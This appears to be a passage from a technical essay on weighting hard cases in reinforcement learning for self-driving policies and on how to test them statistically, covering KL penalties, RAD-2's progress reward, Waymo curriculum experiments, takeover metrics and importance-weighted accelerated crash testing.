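KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference policy π_ref. Suppose the reference policy brakes with probability 0.5 in a given scene. KL is 0.02 if the new policy brakes with probability 0.6, and 0.37 if it brakes with probability 0.9. Small changes therefore add almost no penalty, while large ones need a clear gain in reward to offset it.

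The KL penalty also discourages large changes that would improve the policy. TakeVLA reduces this problem by using a reference policy that has already learned to imitate the expert's takeovers. But this stage trains only on scenes from takeovers and the seconds before them, so the penalty limits drift in those scenes and protects ordinary driving only indirectly. Computing the penalty on a sample of ordinary scenes as well would protect ordinary driving better.

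A stricter method is to freeze parts of the network. During reinforcement learning, TakeVLA updates only its language model, so the part that processes camera images can't forget what it has learned, but it also can't improve. If that part fails to distinguish a box from a shadow, further training of the language model can't fully make up for it.

Ren and colleagues replace recorded paths only within the six seconds before a takeover, which affects roughly 3% of the frames in their takeover recordings. Everywhere else, the model still learns to reproduce the recorded driving. The method therefore doesn't correct mistakes made more than six seconds before a takeover. Behaviour elsewhere may still change, because all the frames train the same parameters.

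### Paying for progress

None of these restrictions removes a reward for driving slowly. *RAD-2* (2026) describes a driving model with an explicit reward for keeping pace. One network proposes paths and another ranks them. The safety reward depends on the lowest time to collision (TTC) in the whole drive, so a single dangerous moment determines it. The progress reward is

r = 1 + min(ρ − 1.05, 0) + min(1.10 − ρ, 0)

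where ρ is the car's progress divided by that of the human driver in the recording. The reward is 1 if the car gets between 5% and 10% further than the human. It falls to 0.75 if the car covers only 80% of the human's distance, and to 0.80 if it covers 130%. A parked car gets −0.05.

RAD-2 also corrects the proposed paths, shortening the distance the car should cover if TTC falls below a threshold and lengthening it if the car lags behind the recording and there is no risk of collision. The training data consist of 10,000 recordings with a raised risk of collision and 10,000 in which the model had driven inefficiently, and the replay buffer keeps a balance between the two kinds. Training on both did better than training on either alone. The model lost efficiency when trained only on the risky recordings and lost safety when trained only on the inefficient ones.

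The drawback is that the human's pace becomes the standard. If the human took a risk and nothing went wrong, the progress reward pushes the car to go slightly faster than the human did, and only the safety reward counteracts this.

### What happened when Waymo changed the share of hard cases

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) studied the share of hard cases using over 14,000 hours of driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo, divided into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, Waymo's car was the only road user moving.

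Bronstein and colleagues trained a network to score the difficulty of each segment by predicting whether Waymo's experimental driving programs would cause a collision or a near miss on that segment in simulation. They then sorted the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained policies to imitate the recorded driving, varying which segments the policies trained on and how often. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 20,000 segments drawn at random from ordinary driving.

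The table gives average results in per cent. Progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver, and "any failure" means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Progress | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 81.1 | 3.28 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 81.9 | 5.91 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 78.0 | 3.10 |
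| Hardest hundredth | 1.39 | 1.53 | 79.4 | 3.66 |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28 | 1.18 | 80.0 | 2.94 |
| Gradual shift towards hard segments | 1.25 | 1.19 | 80.5 | 2.92 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data reduced collisions but also reduced progress. On the easier segments, the resulting model did no better than one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. Adding the easiest tenth restored route-following, but it also doubled the amount of training data.

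The gradual shift had the lowest overall failure rate. It began with equal shares and ended with about 35% of samples from the hardest group and 1% from the easiest. But on the hardest segments, it collided more often than the version trained only on the hardest tenth. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) also treats the order of training scenarios as important. It argues that choosing scenarios for their collision rate may bias training towards the worst cases, without showing which sequence brings improvements that carry over.

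An ordinary benchmark may miss over-caution. Bronstein and colleagues also trained a policy that drew 57% of its samples from the hardest group. In the standard test, where other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, its progress was 80.7%, close to that of the policy trained on a random tenth of the data. They then tested both policies in busier scenes where some other vehicles could react. Progress was 75.5% for this policy and 84.6% for the random-tenth policy, while collision rates were 1.16% and 1.47%. They say the difference in progress needs further investigation. The policy may have waited too readily for other vehicles, but the busier scenes alone could also explain part of the difference.

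They also tested a form of prioritised replay that draws more often from groups on which the policy has a high loss. In the next table, only β, the strength of the importance correction, differs.

| Correction | Collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 1.06 | 0.71 | 81.2 |
| Half (β = 0.5) | 1.47 | 0.90 | 82.6 |
| Full (β = 1) | 1.99 | 1.06 | 82.3 |

Full correction should give the same average update as uniform sampling, which would explain why it removed the benefit but not why it produced more collisions than the random tenth's 1.50%. With full correction, the hardest group soon supplied at least 75% of the samples, leaving less than 3% on average for each of the other nine. A segment from one of those groups then counts about 27 times as much as a hard one. A few ordinary segments with such large weights make the updates noisy, which probably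 harmed the policy.

In some of the clearest evidence on weighting itself, drawing hard cases more often, without correcting for the oversampling, reduced collisions with no loss of average progress. However, this was the best of many versions. The policies also learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to a critic trained on takeovers.

More recently, Hu and colleagues tested SAGE, which requests expert help when its predictions are poor. It succeeded more often than soft actor-critic on both normal and deliberately hostile versions of recorded Waymo scenes, without a substantial loss of efficiency. The tests didn't vary the share of hostile scenes, so they don't show how large that share should be.

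### How many drives are enough?

If a policy completes 50 test drives without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 6%. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small value p, a tester needs about 3 / p drives without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 drives. If one drive fails, the number rises to about 47,000.

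Comparing two policies takes far more drives. If a new weighting halves the failure rate from one in 10,000 drives to one in 20,000, detecting the change with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 470,000 drives with each policy. These figures assume that the drives are independent and represent real traffic, so repeating the same ten routes 3,000 times would not be enough.

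*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the usual estimate of a crash rate as the share of tests that end in a crash when scenarios are drawn at random from natural traffic. With too few tests, this estimate is usually too low or exactly zero. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 drives will include no crash. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

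### Fewer takeovers and lower risk scores

Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so counting them gives more data, but the count can fall just because supervisors trust a new version more. Suppose the old version of a policy gets into 100 dangerous situations over some distance. Its supervisors catch 90 of them and take over needlessly 30 times, for a total of 120 takeovers. The new version gets into just as many dangerous situations over the same distance, but its supervisors trust it more, so they catch only 70 and take over needlessly 10 times. Takeovers fall by a third, from 120 to 80, while uncaught dangerous situations triple, from 10 to 30.

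Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe or leave its task unfinished.

Takeover rates are also hard to compare with crash rates. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, contrast the Californian disengagement rate for 2021 with about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for average American drivers. The disengagement rate is about ten times the crash rate, but many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, so the ratio doesn't show how dangerous the automated cars were relative to human drivers. Feng and colleagues note that critics consider the disengagement rate biased, but say it is arguably the only public statistic that covers different companies' cars.

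A risk score is a poor test of a policy that was trained on it. When Wasif and colleagues removed the time-to-collision cue from RAIL, its average risk score fell from 0.15 to 0.12, although violations rose by more than a third. The score no longer measured how close a collision was, so more dangerous driving was scored as safer.

A policy rewarded for a low score can exploit the same kind of gap. The test should therefore use collisions and at least one near-miss measure not used in training. If the reward uses TTC, for example, the test could use post-encroachment time and the smallest distance to a cyclist.

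Using several measures also reveals changes that a single measure would miss. When Gao and colleagues removed the collision term from TakeVLA's reward, the success rate stayed at 68.8%, but average time to collision (TTC) fell from 8.16 to 7.54 seconds.

### Testing in hostile traffic without exaggerating the danger

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more common, then corrects the results to account for this. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one in 1,000 natural drives, and a tenth of these cut-ins end in a crash. The true crash rate is then one in 10,000 drives. If a tester changes the simulated traffic so that the cut-in happens on half of all drives, 1,000 drives will include about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, a raw crash rate of 5%.

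To correct this, the tester multiplies each crash by a weight:

W = probability of the drive in natural traffic / probability of the drive in the test traffic

The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. In natural traffic, it would take about 500,000 drives to see 50 crashes. Prioritised replay uses importance weights in the same way, but to correct the critic's training rather than a measurement.

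The estimate is unbiased only if every drive that could end in a crash in natural traffic can also occur in the test. If the test traffic never contains a motorcycle between lanes, no weighting can account for the crashes that such motorcycles would cause. If the test makes some kind of crash rarer than it is in natural traffic, the few examples that appear have weights above 1, and the estimate is too low until one appears.

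When several cars behave unusually at many moments, the weight is a product of many ratios and can vary greatly from drive to drive. Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network learned.

They train this network by dense reinforcement learning, which drops the steps where no crash is near, more than 99% of the total, and connects the remaining critical steps. A drive without a crash earns a reward of zero, and a crash earns a penalty that grows with its weight. The network therefore learns to produce the crashes that are most likely in natural traffic, since those can have small weights. In one experiment, the network collected its own training data instead of using a fixed policy. The finished test underestimated the true crash rate, even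 though crashes had become more frequent during training, which looked like progress.

In simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway, the hostile traffic produced a crash in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷. After weighting, the estimates agreed with those from natural traffic, including estimates for crash types and near misses. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in the crash rate because crashes with unequal weights carry less information, so the accelerated test needed about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

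Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks, with virtual cars around it that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million tests per track in natural traffic.

"Unbiased" here means the result matches the one from simulated natural traffic. If that simulation has the wrong share of reckless drivers, the accelerated test reproduces the error. The experiments also varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so they don't cover rain or a worn road surface. They measured crashes and near misses, so comfort and progress need a separate test in ordinary traffic, which is easy to run because ordinary traffic is common.

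### A fair comparison

As in the experiment proposed for RAIL, researchers should change only the weighting and keep the data, the number of updates and the hours of human supervision the same. They should also use the same rule to choose which saved version of each policy to test, and apply it to data not used for the final results. The rule can itself favour caution, as when Bronstein and colleagues chose the version with the fewest collisions and road departures without considering progress.

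The results for rare danger and ordinary driving should stay separate, because a combined average depends on the mix of tests. For example, if dangerous scenes make up 1% of real driving, they would count for only 1% of an average weighted to match it.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in dangerous scenes | 20% | 10% |
| Failures in ordinary driving | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Average if half the tests are dangerous | 10.1% | 5.1% |
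| Average on real roads | 0.30% | 0.35% |

The new policy looks twice as good in the mixed test, but it fails more often on real roads. Researchers who want a single figure should weight the two results by how common each kind of driving is, and consider how severe the failures are.

Finding no significant difference in ordinary driving isn't enough to show that it is protected, since a small test would rarely find one. Before the experiment, the researchers should decide how much loss they would accept, such as one percentage point of progress. They should then run enough tests to rule out a larger loss.

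The number of training runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. In Bronstein and colleagues' results, progress had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs for the random tenth and 4.2 points for the hardest tenth. If a new weighting varied as little as the random tenth and did not actually reduce progress, 17 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. If it varied as much as the hardest tenth, the same test would need about 120 runs of each. That much variation is also a practical problem, because a carmaker that trains its model only once might get a poor run.
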